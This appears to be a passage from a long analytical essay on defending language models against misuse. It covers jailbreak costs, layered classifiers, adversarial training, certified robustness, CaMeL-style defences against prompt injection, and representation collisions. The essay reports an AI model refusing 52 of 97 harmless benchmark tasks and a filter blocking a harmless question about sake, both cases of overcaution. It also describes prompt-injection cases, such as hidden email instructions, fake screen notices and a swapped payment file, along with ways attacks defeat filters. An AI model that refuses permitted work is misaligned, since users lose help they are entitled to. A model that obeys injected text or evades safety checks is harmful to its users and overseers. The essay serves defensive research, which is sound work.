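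Extra layers also inconvenience harmless users. Three independent filters that each wrongly block 1% of harmless requests together block almost 3%. When Gleave once asked Claude Fable 5 how sake is fermented, the system treated this as a sensitive biology question and switched him to another model.

Some evidence suggests that real layers don't all miss the same attacks. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Misuse Detection with Self-Assessment*, describe a method in which Claude assesses the safety of each conversation right after it responds. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the method flagged 78% of the conversations that a stronger classifier rated potentially harmful. It has also uncovered large-scale misuse that Anthropic's other methods had missed, even though an attacker may have just talked the model making the assessment into helping. Zhang and colleagues don't report how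 often an attack that beats one layer also beats the next, which is the number needed for this arithmetic.

### Hints, automation and copying

The obvious objection to the cipher comparison is that a wrong key reveals nothing, while an attacker can tell from a model's answers which attempts came close. Anthropic's contestants had their answers graded, and on one question they needed at least 40 rounds of grading. A real attacker has no such grader, but can still tell a flat refusal from a partial answer. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive attacks, which they say can be especially effective against the best-defended models but cost much more to run. Their prices are therefore for an attacker who ignores most of the hints in a model's answers.

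A bank card's PIN may be a better comparison than a cipher. It has only 10,000 possible values, but a thief who gets three tries before the bank blocks the card has a 0.03% chance of guessing it. A company that runs its own model can similarly ban accounts that keep attacking the model. Gleave considers bans weak for now, because resellers supply new accounts cheaply. Anthropic has barred users in China, but he says everyone he knows there has an account. He suggests a minimum deposit. If each account required a $100 deposit and lasted 50 tries, 1,000 tries would take $2,000 in deposits and 40 tries only $100. How much a deposit deters attackers therefore depends on how independent the layers are.

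Automation can suddenly lower the price of an attack. According to CNAS (2026), an American security think tank, by January 2026 Anthropic's defences had survived 1,700 hours of red teaming without a universal jailbreak. The next month, Britain's AI Security Institute developed a more powerful attack method. A measured price, whether for attacking a model or breaking a cipher, holds only for the methods known at the time.

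Defenders have also made attacks harder. Davies, in *State of Jailbreaks*, reported that the time needed to break some models rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours within six months, although every system eventually failed. More capable models were hardly any more resistant, and he attributes the gains to investment in engineering. Gleave believed for most of a decade that nobody would solve the problem, but he now thinks defenders have the advantage in the important case where an attacker wants detailed, harmful help from a language model. The attacker must get the model to understand the request and keep cooperating for thousands of tokens without any monitor noticing, whereas someone attacking an image classifier only has to change a label. He is less hopeful about requests that are equally useful to attackers and defenders, which are common in computer security.

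Another objection is that one person can pay for an attack and everyone else can copy it. If a universal jailbreak costs $14,000 to find and 1,000 people use it, the cost is $14 per user. Defenders reply that they can repair the weakness. Anthropic said in 2025 that it could often adjust its classifiers within one to ten days. It offered up to $26,000 for a report of a universal jailbreak and paid firms to watch forums and black markets for others. If each jailbreak lasted ten days, a twelve-week project would need nine of them. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret may be able to use it for longer, but has fewer people to share the cost with.

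Once attackers have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can't repair their copy. Gleave told Cognitive Revolution that FAR.AI had never needed more than a few hours to break a leading open-weight model. Attackers can also choose among models, so even if one developer makes its own model hard to break, the public is only as safe as the most easily broken model that can give the same help.

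### What would refute the view

People who hold the price view could dismiss almost any successful attack as expensive. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions a universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had resisted FAR.AI's tests, to help with cyberattacks. Whether this counts against the view depends on what the attack cost and who could afford it. A fair test needs a target price set in advance, based on what attackers can spend. In 2025, Anthropic declined to set a numerical target because it lacked solid statistics on the risk, and promised "significant obstacles" instead.

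The view would be hard to defend if the best-guarded models became no more expensive to break over several releases, even as their developers spent more on defence. The argument from shared mechanisms would fail if red teams kept finding new mechanisms as easily as before, or if defences against a known mechanism left most of its variants working. Extra layers would add little protection if attacks that beat one layer nearly always beat the rest. And if investigators traced most of the serious harm to single answers or single actions by agents, making universal jailbreaks expensive would do little to prevent that harm.

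## The view that the model must be repaired or its powers limited

A defender who doesn't expect filters to stop attacks reliably can train the model so that fewer attacks work on it, or accept that an attack will sometimes fool the model and limit what the model can do when that happens. Neither option requires anything outside the model to recognise an attack.

### Training on the worst case

In ordinary training, a program adjusts a network's weights to make the loss small on average. The loss is a number that measures how wrong the network's output is. Adversarial training instead uses the worst loss an attacker could cause near each training example. If θ stands for the weights, x for an image, y for its correct label, δ for a change to the image and L for the loss, the program looks for

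min over θ of the average, over all pairs (x, y), of [ max over δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

where no value in δ may be larger than ε. This limit is called the perturbation budget. *Auto-ART* (2026), which combines a literature survey with a testing tool, credits Madry and colleagues with putting the problem in this form.

Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly. CIFAR-10, a standard test, consists of small photographs in ten categories such as cats and ships. Each photograph is 3,072 numbers, and the usual budget allows each number to change by up to 8 of its 256 brightness steps in either direction. One photograph can therefore have up to about 10^3,780 versions. The training program searches for a version with a high loss by shifting every number slightly in the direction that raises the loss, bringing any number that exceeds the budget back within it, and repeating this perhaps ten times.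 It then adjusts the weights to lower the loss on the result. Unlike a pattern-based filter, the network is therefore trained against attacks made for its current weights.

Each of the ten steps takes about as much computation as an ordinary training step, so training takes roughly eleven times as much computation in total. Using a single step would cut this to about double, but the network may then learn to resist only one-step attacks and suddenly lose its resistance to stronger ones. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026), this ruined half the runs of one fast method. With an added safeguard, none of the four runs failed this way, and a small network labelled about 50% of the test photographs correctly under strong attack, almost the same as with the slower method.

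That percentage is the network's robust accuracy, the share of test images it still gets right after an attack has searched the whole budget for a way to fool it. RobustBench, a public ranking, measures it with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 186 networks from the ranking with networks that had no adversarial training. The most robust of the 98 in the main CIFAR-10 category had a robust accuracy of 75.28%. It labelled 93.6% of unaltered photographs correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary classifier. An ordinary classifier's robust accuracy is close to zero, so the gain is large. But the robust network makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on unaltered photographs, and it still gets a quarter of the photographs wrong under attack. Bunzel published the comparison in July 2026, but the newest networks in it date from 2024.

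Part of the accuracy gap comes from comparing networks of different designs. Across the category, robust networks trail the best ordinary classifier by 12 points on average, but they trail ordinary networks of the same or a similar design by only 7.6. The gap is larger on harder tests. On ImageNet, which has a thousand categories of photographs, the ten most robust networks average 77.9% on unaltered pictures, against 91% for the best ordinary one, even though the attack budget is half as large. Making good use of more computing power takes more than training the same network for longer, because the best network size and the best amount of training data change with the computing budget. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024) fitted power laws to both relationships.

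A robust accuracy of 75% is also an upper limit, because a better attack might succeed on the photographs where these four failed. *Auto-ART* reports that when AutoAttack's creators retested more than 50 defended models, most of the published figures were over ten points too high.

### What a certificate covers

A certificate is a proof that no change within a stated distance alters an image's label. The best-known way to get one for a large network is randomised smoothing, which *Auto-ART* traces to Cohen and colleagues. A program makes many copies of the image, adds random noise to each, has the network label them, and returns the most common label.

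Suppose the noise in each value follows a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a noisy copy gets the winning label with probability p. An attacker moves the image by a distance r, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. This shifts the distribution of noisy copies, but if r is small, the new distribution mostly overlaps the old one. In the worst case, the winning label's probability falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), where Φ(z) is the chance that a standard bell curve gives a value below z. The label keeps its majority as long as that probability is above one half, which holds for every r below σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

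For example, suppose σ is 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the network labels all of 1,000 noisy copies "cat". Then p is at least 99.3%, with 99.9% confidence, and the safe distance is 0.25 × 2.46, or about 0.62. The smoothed classifier will label every image within that distance "cat", including images nobody has tested, which is a guarantee no red team can offer.

But the region is small. If an attacker spreads the change evenly over a CIFAR-10 photograph, a distance of 0.62 allows less than three brightness steps per value. Changing every value by eight steps would be a distance of 1.74. More noise would widen the region but also make the photograph harder to label. The certificate doesn't show that "cat" is the right answer, and it doesn't cover a rotated photograph or one with a sticker on it, because those changes are too large. The network also has to run 1,000 times for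 each photograph.

None of this carries over easily to free text. A distance limit makes sense for images because a small enough change leaves the picture looking the same to a person, so the correct label stays the same. Adding "not" to a sentence changes one token and can reverse the meaning, while translating the sentence changes nearly every token and preserves the meaning. A developer could still certify that a filter's classification of a prompt stays the same under any change of up to twenty tokens. But someone writing a jailbreak doesn't have to start from a prompt the filter has already classified, or stay within twenty tokens of it. Majority voting is also a problem, because a thousand noisy copies of a question may produce a thousand different answers.

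### Training judgment into a language model

Ball and colleagues take their theorems on filters to mean that an aligned system's intelligence "cannot be separated from its judgment", so the judgment has to be inside the model. The theorems don't show that training can give a model this judgment.

Developers train language models to prioritise users' instructions over anything written in a document, and there is some evidence that this works. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran the same 949 prompt injections against five models with no other defence. The attacks succeeded 36.1% of the time against GPT-4.1 and 24.6% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, two models from 2025. They succeeded 1.5% of the time against the newer Claude Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5. But the test was static, and Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that a large contest with adaptive attacks found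 weaknesses in every leading model it covered. Claude Fable 5 was also too cautious, refusing 52 of the 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it associated the test environment with attacks.

Florian Tramèr of ETH Zurich has worked on attacks and defences for images and text. He told Schmidt Sciences, in *How to Stop an AI Agent From Being Fooled*, that models have become better at telling instructions from data but are "still very, very far from being reliable". He helped design CaMeL, which doesn't rely on models to tell the two apart.

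### Limiting what a fooled model can do

In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that an outsider tricks into using its special powers on the outsider's behalf. In the NCSC's December 2025 guidance, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C calls a language model an "inherently confusable" deputy. He advises designers to consider the worst an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the model can use, and to restrict those tools with ordinary code. He also mentions a rule that a model reading someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. Under this rule, an assistant that has opened a stranger's email couldn't send anything from the user's account. The Record, a security news site, reports that the rule's author admitted it would "massively limit" what agents can do.

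*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, a March 2025 paper by Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich, presents CaMeL, which lets an assistant read emails from strangers and still send messages. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting. CaMeL passes this request to a first language model, which never sees any email. That model writes a short program that fetches the latest email, extracts Bob's address from it, and sends the reminder to that address.

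The interpreter, an ordinary piece of software, then runs the program. For the second step, it gives the email to a second language model, which has no tools and can return only an email address. Suppose the email contains a hidden instruction to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger. The second model may try to follow it but has no way to forward anything, and the attacker can't add a fourth step because the first model has already finished the program.

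The attacker could still get the second model to return a false address, a gap that Debenedetti and colleagues pointed out in the two-model design Willison had proposed in 2023. In CaMeL, the interpreter labels every value with its source and with who may read it. The address came from an email, so the interpreter treats it as untrusted. A rule for the sending step allows only recipients the user trusts, and the interpreter asks the user to approve any other. The interpreter thus marks the difference between data and instructions, which a language model has no way to do, so rewording an instruction does not help an attacker add a step.

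Schulhoff first described CaMeL as an assistant that chooses its own permissions before starting work. An assistant asked only to summarise emails would give itself no permission to send any. But if the user also asked it to forward some, it would need permission to send, and he thought a hidden instruction could then exploit that permission. In February 2026 he added a note calling this account a "mischaracterization" and saying that the attack doesn't work against CaMeL as originally built. When the user names the recipient, the program sets the recipient before either model reads an email, so permission to send doesn't let an attacker choose where messages go. The note doesn't affect two of his objections, that detailed rules take skill and time to write and that nobody can always know in advance which permissions a task will need.

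### The loss of usefulness

AgentDojo, the usual benchmark for such defences, has 97 ordinary tasks in simulated email, banking, messaging and travel accounts, along with attacks hidden in the material the agent reads. Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025), in *Indirect Prompt Injections*, tested an undefended GPT-4o agent and compared its results with those published for CaMeL. The undefended agent completed 83% of the ordinary tasks, and 58% of attacks on it succeeded. With CaMeL, no attacks succeeded, but the agent completed only 54% of the tasks.

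CaMeL's zero successful attacks on the benchmark are weaker evidence than they look. Bhagwatkar and colleagues also got zero, with 74% of the tasks completed, by having a language model remove suspicious instructions from everything the agent read. They concluded that the benchmark's attacks were too weak. CaMeL's structure is a better reason to trust it, because the model that writes the program never reads an attacker's text.

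To measure why CaMeL completes fewer tasks, Peters-Gill and colleagues later switched off its rules about data and kept only the fixed program. The fixed program alone reduced the share of industrial maintenance tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average across the five models, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest. Most failures happened because the first model had to commit to a program before seeing any data. An ordinary agent that finds something unexpected in a file can take another step, but CaMeL can follow only the paths already in its program. *SecureClaw* (2026) found a similar pattern on AgentDojo, where CaMeL completed 29 of 97 ordinary tasks and a system that lets the agent decide as it goes completed 59.

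A separate drawback of the rules about data is that CaMeL completes fewer tasks with them. In *The LLMbda Calculus*, Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) ran CaMeL on AgentDojo's banking tasks with two recent models. Without the rules, CaMeL succeeded in 66 of 96 runs, and attacks succeeded in five of 622 completed attack runs. With the rules, no attack succeeded, but CaMeL succeeded in only 36 of 96 runs. The rules nearly halved the number of successful runs to stop the roughly 1% of attacks that had succeeded without them. They would probably matter more against an attacker who adapted to CaMeL and targeted only the values that the program passes along.

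If the interpreter asks the user to approve risky steps, more tasks can go ahead. But Willison worries that people who see many requests will tire of them and start approving them without reading. He notes that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a fraudulent message when he was jet-lagged.

### What still gets through

A system of several CaMeL agents can be less secure than each agent alone. Peters-Gill and colleagues built one in which a coordinating agent copied text from a database into its instructions to a second agent. The second agent treated the whole message, including an instruction hidden in the database text, as a trusted request from its user. Across the five models, giving each agent its own CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 12.9% to 0.2%, and all the remaining attacks succeeded in this way. The rate fell to zero when the researchers made agents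 pass data separately from instructions.

Garby and colleagues found gaps in CaMeL's interpreter too. The interpreter marks a value as secret when a secret, such as an account balance, causes the program to change that value. But if the secret causes the program to skip the change, the value stays unmarked, and an observer who sees that it hasn't changed can infer the secret. Programmers can repair faults like this, and Garby and colleagues built an interpreter with a computer-checked proof that its tracking is sound.

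False information is harder to deal with. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design to agents that look at a screen and click on it. The program must include branches for whatever might appear, such as a cookie notice. The adapted design kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models, and an attacker couldn't add steps to the program. However, a fake notice could steer the program into a branch that served the attacker. A rule can't check a click the way it can check who receives an email, because a click at some point on a screen has no fixed meaning.

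Even a perfect interpreter can't stop an attack through a document that the user has told the agent to trust. Garby and colleagues built an agent whose program can approve certain uses of untrusted data in advance. It completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did with its rules turned off, and only two of 1,296 attack runs succeeded. In both, the user had told the agent to read a file and make the payment it described, and the attacker had replaced the file with a false request. The agent did what its user asked, and to refuse, it would have had to judge whether the request was plausible, which brings back the problem of judgment.

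Developers and officials don't describe prompt injection as solved. Debenedetti and colleagues answer "No" when they raise the question in their own paper, citing the work of writing and maintaining the rules. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, another 2025 paper, summarised by Willison and written by eleven people from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft, recommends designs that deliberately keep agents "from solving arbitrary tasks". David C tells buyers to beware of products that claim to stop prompt injection, and says that a language model may be the wrong tool if a system can't tolerate the remaining risk. He fears a repeat of the history of database injection, which peaked around 2010, after many websites had been built without protection, and became rare only after a decade of break-ins.

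### When the answer is the harm

Limits on actions don't protect against a person who asks a chatbot for help with a weapon, because the harm is in the text of the answer, which the chatbot can write without tools. CaMeL would not treat the request as suspect, because it is designed to treat the user's requests as trusted and only what the agent reads as untrusted. If the user asks only for a summary of an email, CaMeL also can't stop an instruction hidden in the email from making the second model write a misleading summary.

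Schulhoff accordingly gives firms and frontier labs different advice. He tells firms that a chatbot without access to private data or other software needs no guardrail against dangerous answers, since a user could get the same answers from a public model. He advises them to restrict permissions, isolate any code that an agent runs, and concentrate their red teaming on the model's connections to other software. This advice assumes that a firm's model can't give dangerous answers that public models can't, so a company that trained a model on its own unpublished virus research, for example, couldn't rely on it.

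He thinks only the labs that build the models can prevent harmful answers. He wants them to test their models with adaptive attacks instead of fixed sets of prompts, but he knows of no especially promising research on the defence itself. Leaving dangerous material out of the training data is much harder when the same knowledge has ordinary uses. To repair a security flaw, for example, a model usually has to understand how the flaw works.

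## Whether different inputs end up with the same representation

A filter that judges an input, or a model trained to refuse some inputs, works from the input's representation. If a harmful input had the same representation as a harmless one at some layer, no training could teach the later layers to tell them apart. Researchers can easily produce different images that ordinary image classifiers represent in nearly the same way. Language models seem to give different prompts different representations, but their guardrails still fail.

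### What a layer discards

Suppose the first layer of a network turns the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 photograph into 512 features, each a weighted sum of all 3,072. A change to the photograph leaves a feature the same if the changes to the pixels, multiplied by that feature's weights, add up to zero. That is one linear equation in 3,072 unknowns, and the 512 features give 512 equations. Together they have at least 3,072 − 512 = 2,560 independent solutions, which span the layer's null space. Adding any combination of these solutions to the photograph produces a new image with the same 512 features as the original.

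Pixel values must be whole numbers from 0 to 255, but a solution of the equations rarely meets this requirement. Rounding it changes the features slightly, so the result is usually a near-collision. Exact collisions must also exist, because a computer stores the features in fewer bits than the photograph. A photograph takes 3,072 × 8 = 24,576 bits, while 512 features of 32 bits each take 16,384. On average, 2^8,192 possible photographs, or about 10^2,466, share each possible list of features.

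A classifier has to discard some information, since a cat is still a cat in dimmer light. The danger depends on which changes fall into the null space. If the layer's weights were random, the features would capture, on average, only 512/3,072, or one sixth, of the squared difference between a photograph of a cat and one of a ship. Adding the part of the difference they miss to the cat photograph would give an image with exactly the cat's features. A person would see this image as a noisy ship, because it would be 91% of the original distance away from the cat and only 41% away from the ship.

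A trained layer should do much better than this. Photographs differ mostly in broad patterns of light and dark, and a layer that keeps those patterns loses mainly fine detail. Counting dimensions therefore proves that many changes to an input leave its representation the same, but only experiments can show whether any of those changes matter to people.

### Two opposite failures

An ordinary adversarial example shows a network being too sensitive to a change that people hardly notice. A network can also be too invariant, meaning that a change that people consider decisive has no effect on it. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018), in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability*, gave this failure a definition. Let G(x) be what the network computes from an image x up to some chosen point, such as a layer's activations or the final scores, and let o(x) be the class a human judge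 would assign. An invariance-based adversarial example of x is a different image x* for which

G(x*) = G(x), but o(x*) ≠ o(x).

The same image can be an example of both failures, depending on the image it is compared with. Suppose a network labels a photograph of a dog correctly but labels a slightly altered copy "cat". The copy is almost identical to the original but gets a different label. It also gets the same label as a photograph of a cat, even though it shows a different animal.

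If G is only the final label, every ordinary mistake meets the definition, because a dog that the network labels "cat" gets the same label as the cats it classifies correctly. Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) pointed this out in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* and added a limit on how far apart the two images may be. The other way to make the test informative is to require the two images to match in much more than their label.

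### Searching for colliding images

Jacobsen and colleagues matched all the scores, using a network that discards nothing until its last step. It turns an image into an equally long list of numbers through reversible steps, so a program can also run it backwards to turn a list into an image. For ImageNet's thousand categories, the network uses a thousand of these numbers as its scores and ignores the rest. The researchers combined the scores from one image with the ignored numbers from another and ran the network backwards. The new image looked like the second one but had exactly the same thousand scores as the first. They could combine almost any content with any set of scores this way.

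The network misclassified 29.5% of ImageNet's validation images, an unremarkable result next to two standard classifiers of the time, ResNet-18 (30.4%) and ResNet-50 (24.7%). To check whether the reversible design caused the failure, the researchers also attacked ResNet-152, which can't run backwards. They adjusted an image step by step until its scores nearly matched another image's, and found the same failure.

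"Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability" traces part of the problem to the usual training loss, which rewards a network for scores that predict the label. Once a few features predict it well, the network gains little by using the others. In a simple test, a network learned to tell points on a small sphere from points on a larger one, in 100 dimensions. It classified every point correctly, yet the researchers could move points from the small sphere to the large one without changing its answer. A second classifier, trained only on the numbers that the network had computed but not used for its answer, didn't have this fault, so those numbers contained the information the network needed.

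Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, matched the last layer before the scores, which in ResNet-50 has 2,048 activations. Given a source image x₁ and a target image x₂, they searched for the change δ that minimises

‖R(x₁ + δ) − R(x₂)‖,

where R is the representation at that layer and the bars stand for distance. This procedure is called representation inversion. With an ordinary ResNet-50, the altered image still looked much like the source, but its representation was almost the same as the target's. A picture of one thing thus nearly collided with a picture of something else, and finding the pair took no more than picking two images and running the search.

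When the researchers repeated the search on adversarially trained networks, the altered image came to resemble the target. When they limited how far the search could move from the source, it couldn't get close to the target's representation until the limit was far larger than any change used in training. Such networks may still give dissimilar images nearly the same representation, since a failed search proves little, but this method no longer finds those pairs.

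*Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks* (Feather, Leclerc and colleagues, 2023) measured what people see, which neither of the previous experiments did. Each of its experiments had about 20 participants. In the study of vision, metamers are physically different stimuli that look the same to a person, such as two mixtures of light that produce the same yellow. The researchers made the equivalent for a network, called a model metamer, by adjusting random noise until the network's activations at a chosen layer nearly matched those for a natural image. They kept a metamer only if the match was far closer than between random pairs of images and the network gave the metamer and the natural image the same label. Participants then sorted the metamers into 16 categories.

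Metamers from early layers looked like the original pictures. For the last layers, people's accuracy fell almost to chance (about 6% with 16 categories), although the networks recognised these metamers as readily as the originals. This happened with all ten standard vision networks in the main experiments, and with four that had learned without labels. People did similarly badly at identifying spoken words from the late-layer metamers of two speech networks. Adversarial training made metamers easier for people to recognise, while training on random changes of the same size did not. Even so, no network produced late-layer metamers that people recognised as well as natural images.

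Other networks often failed to recognise the metamers too, so each network seems to have blind spots of its own. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues had measured this in *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022), using two copies of ResNet-18 that differed only in their random starting weights. On ordinary photographs, the two networks' representations had a similarity of 0.97 out of 1. The researchers then built pairs of images that had nearly the same representation in one network and compared their representations in the other. The similarity was only about 0.6, though it was 0.93 for two adversarially trained copies. When they picked the pairs specifically to have different representations in the second network, similarity fell below 0.1 even for the adversarially trained networks.

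Vision transformers have the same weakness. *Intriguing Equivalence Structures of the Embedding Space of Vision Transformers* (2024) reports images that people can't tell apart but whose representations differ widely, and very different images whose representations are almost identical. In *MAME*, Kamao, Ono and colleagues (2026) reversed the usual procedure by changing a picture along features taken from an adversarially trained ResNet-50 until people noticed. People were less sensitive to changes in the early layers' features than in the late layers', so the mismatch with human vision may begin well before the last layers, where Feather and colleagues found it most severe.

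### When robustness makes a network too invariant

Adversarial training made the representations in these experiments more like human perception, but it can make the final label worse. A network trained to keep its label fixed under every change up to some size will keep it even when the change turns the picture into something else. Tramèr and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with 40 people as judges. One classifier was proven to label at least 87% of test digits correctly even if an attacker changed every pixel by up to 0.4 (on a scale from 0 to 1). The researchers wrote a program that used such changes to turn one digit into another, for example by making a 3 look more like a similarly shaped 5. They also altered 50 digits by hand.

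The classifier kept the original label for 96% of the program's 100 images, as expected from the proof. But it agreed with people on only 63% of them, because some now looked like different digits. On the handmade images it agreed with people 12% of the time, about as often as random guessing among ten digits would. The proof was correct, but it depended on the assumption that no change within the limit alters the right answer.

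An undefended network did better than every defended one on the images whose meaning had changed. A smaller limit alone doesn't fix this, because a limit small enough to exclude every change in meaning also excludes many harmless changes. Tramèr and colleagues showed that a measure of distance that always agreed with people would be as hard to build as a perfect classifier. Their result is consistent with that of Engstrom and colleagues, who matched a whole layer, because a network can represent two digits differently and still give them the same label.

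### The theorem for language models

*Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that decoder-only transformers, the design behind most language models, are almost always injective, meaning that they give different inputs different representations. The proof concerns the last token's representation, which the model uses to predict the next token. If a model's weights start at random real values and training takes any finite number of ordinary gradient steps, then with probability one, no two prompts within the model's length limit have the same last-token representation.

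The proof fixes two different prompts and treats the model's weights, θ, as the variable. Let h(θ) be the squared distance between the two representations, so the prompts collide when h(θ) = 0. A transformer combines sums, products, exponentials and other very smooth operations, which makes h an analytic function. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set with zero volume. For example, x² + y² − 1 is zero only on a circle, which has no area.

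One choice of weights that separates the prompts is enough to show that h isn't zero everywhere. If the last tokens differ, the model can ignore everything else and pass on the last token. If the last tokens match, one part of the model can copy the token from the first position where the prompts differ into the last representation. The weights that make this pair collide therefore have zero volume, so the chance of drawing them at random is zero. A length limit leaves only finitely many pairs of prompts, so the chance that any pair collides is also zero.

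The probability of a collision stays at zero after every training step, because a gradient step is itself an analytic function of the weights. It can stretch and bend a region of weight space, but it can't flatten the region into a set with no volume, except at points that together have no volume themselves.

This is consistent with the null space because the two arguments concern different inputs. The argument for the 2,560 directions treats pixels as able to take any real value, while prompts are separate points. On separate points, even a layer with a single output can be injective. For example, a layer could take two pixels, a and b, and compute a + √2 × b. Because √2 is irrational, no two different pairs of whole numbers give the same result. Yet the pair (239, 0) gives 239 and the pair (0, 169) gives about 239.002, on a scale that runs to 616, so the outputs for two very different inputs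 are almost identical. A theorem that rules out only exact collisions therefore doesn't limit how close the representations of two prompts can be.

Nikolaou and colleagues therefore measured the distances between the last-token representations of 100,000 passages from web pages, Wikipedia, computer code and other texts. They compared every pair, about five billion, in each of six models. They counted a distance below one millionth as a collision and found none. In Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest distance was 0.001 after the first layer and 0.62 after the last. They then added every possible next token to each of the ten prompts with the closest representations and compared more than 343 billion pairs per model, again finding no collisions.

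These numbers are large, but the tests are less demanding than those on images. Randomly chosen photographs don't come close to colliding either, which is why Feather and colleagues could use random pairs as their standard of dissimilarity. The colliding images came from searches designed to bring two representations together. The second test on language models starts from the closest prompts, but it varies only one token.

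The researchers provide stronger evidence by recovering prompts exactly from their representations. Their program takes the representation of every token at one layer and works from left to right, trying possible tokens until one reproduces the representation at that position. It recovered all 100 prompts, each 20 tokens long, from the small model GPT-2, in an average of 28 seconds per prompt. Recovering a prompt from the last token's representation alone is possible in principle, but they leave an efficient method to future work.

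Later papers build on the theorem. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches an extension from representations to outputs, so that any two different prompts also give different next-token probabilities. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) shows that when a model's activations are altered directly to change its behaviour, almost surely no prompt could produce the altered activations. A red team that causes a failure this way has therefore not shown that a user could cause it with a prompt.

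### What finite precision changes

The theorem assumes real numbers with infinitely many digits, but computers store numbers with finite precision. A representation of 4,096 numbers with 16 bits each holds 65,536 bits, so it has 2^65,536 possible values. Each token from a vocabulary of 128,000 carries about 16.97 bits. Beyond about 3,860 tokens (65,536 / 16.97), there are more possible prompts than representations, so some prompts must share one. At 100,000 tokens, an average of about 10^491,000 prompts share each possible representation.

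This count proves that exact collisions exist in any such model that accepts long prompts, but it doesn't help anyone find one. If the representations were spread evenly, random search would need around 2^32,768 prompts before two collided, and both would almost certainly be gibberish. The count also covers only a single token's representation, while a model keeps information about the earlier tokens and can use it when it writes the next word.

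Representations aren't spread evenly, however, and some simple prompts have nearly the same representation at much shorter lengths. Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses! Information over-squashing in language tasks*, compared a sequence of ones with the same sequence plus one more. A transformer combines information from different tokens by taking weighted averages, and one more identical token hardly changes an average. In Google's Gemma 7B, the two representations differed by little more than rounding error at about 50 digits. Gemini 1.5 was asked for the last digit of a row of ones that ended in a zero, and it began to answer "one" when the row reached about 300 digits.

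Rounding can erase the difference between two inputs. For example, the average of 1,000 ones and a single zero is 0.999, but bf16, a common 16-bit number format, rounds this to 1, the same as the average of all ones. Barbero and colleagues proved that, if information about distant positions fades, the representations of a sequence and of the same sequence with its last token repeated get arbitrarily close as the sequence grows. Adding a comma after every third digit kept the representations well apart, so the problem depends on repetition as well as length. *Complexity-theoretic tradeoffs between precision and expressivity in transformers* (2026) shows that a transformer with one layer and a single narrow attention unit needs at least m/2 bits of precision to check whether two strings of m bits are equal.

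These results fit with those of Nikolaou and colleagues, who sampled ordinary text and code, where long runs of one token are rare. They also found no collisions after quantising the models' *weights*, a common way to save memory by storing each weight in fewer bits, in this case 4 or 8.

von Strauss (2025), in *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness*, quantised the activations instead. He ran models from the Llama and Qwen families on prompts from a collection of 100,000 texts, saved the last-token representations, and rounded every number in them to one of a few evenly spaced levels. At full precision and at 8 bits, no two prompts collided. At 4 bits, which allows about 16 levels, 1,713 pairs collided in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

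He also derived a condition under which rounding can't make two representations collide. If the levels are a distance s apart, rounding moves each number by at most s/2, and a list of 4,096 numbers by at most √4,096 × s/2 = 32s. Two representations can then move at most 64s closer together, so they can't collide if they started further apart than that. At 4 bits, this guarantee requires the smallest distance between any two prompts' representations to be more than eight times the largest single activation. The collisions appeared in the deeper layers, which didn't meet this requirement.

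The experiment was harsher than normal practice because von Strauss set the levels by the largest activation in each layer, so a few extreme values made the steps coarse for all the others. He notes that better methods exist. He also rounded the representations only after the model had finished, so the collisions show what a detector reading heavily compressed activations might miss, but not that a model running at 4 bits confuses these prompts. A developer who compresses activations to reduce the computing resources such a detector needs could use his condition to check how much information is lost.

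### Different representations, same verdict

*Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (2026) calls a language model's last-token representation a "functionally lossless copy" of the prompt. If so, a guardrail that reads the representation has all the information in the prompt. Guardrails still miss attacks, and one possible reason is that keeping prompts distinct is much easier than sorting them by meaning. A representation could keep every prompt distinct and still scatter the harmful ones among the harmless ones. Similarly, a cryptographic hash function turns any file into a short code, and nobody expects to find two different files with the same code. But the codes look random, so they can't be used to recognise new malware.

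Real representations are far more orderly than hash codes, which is why probes work as well as they do. But a probe still has to reduce the representation to a single decision. Suppose it multiplies 4,096 activations by 4,096 weights, adds up the results and blocks the prompt if the sum exceeds a threshold. By the same arithmetic as for the 512 features, the activations can change in at least 4,095 independent directions without changing the sum. A harmful prompt's activations can therefore differ from those of every harmless prompt in thousands of ways without pushing the sum over the threshold.

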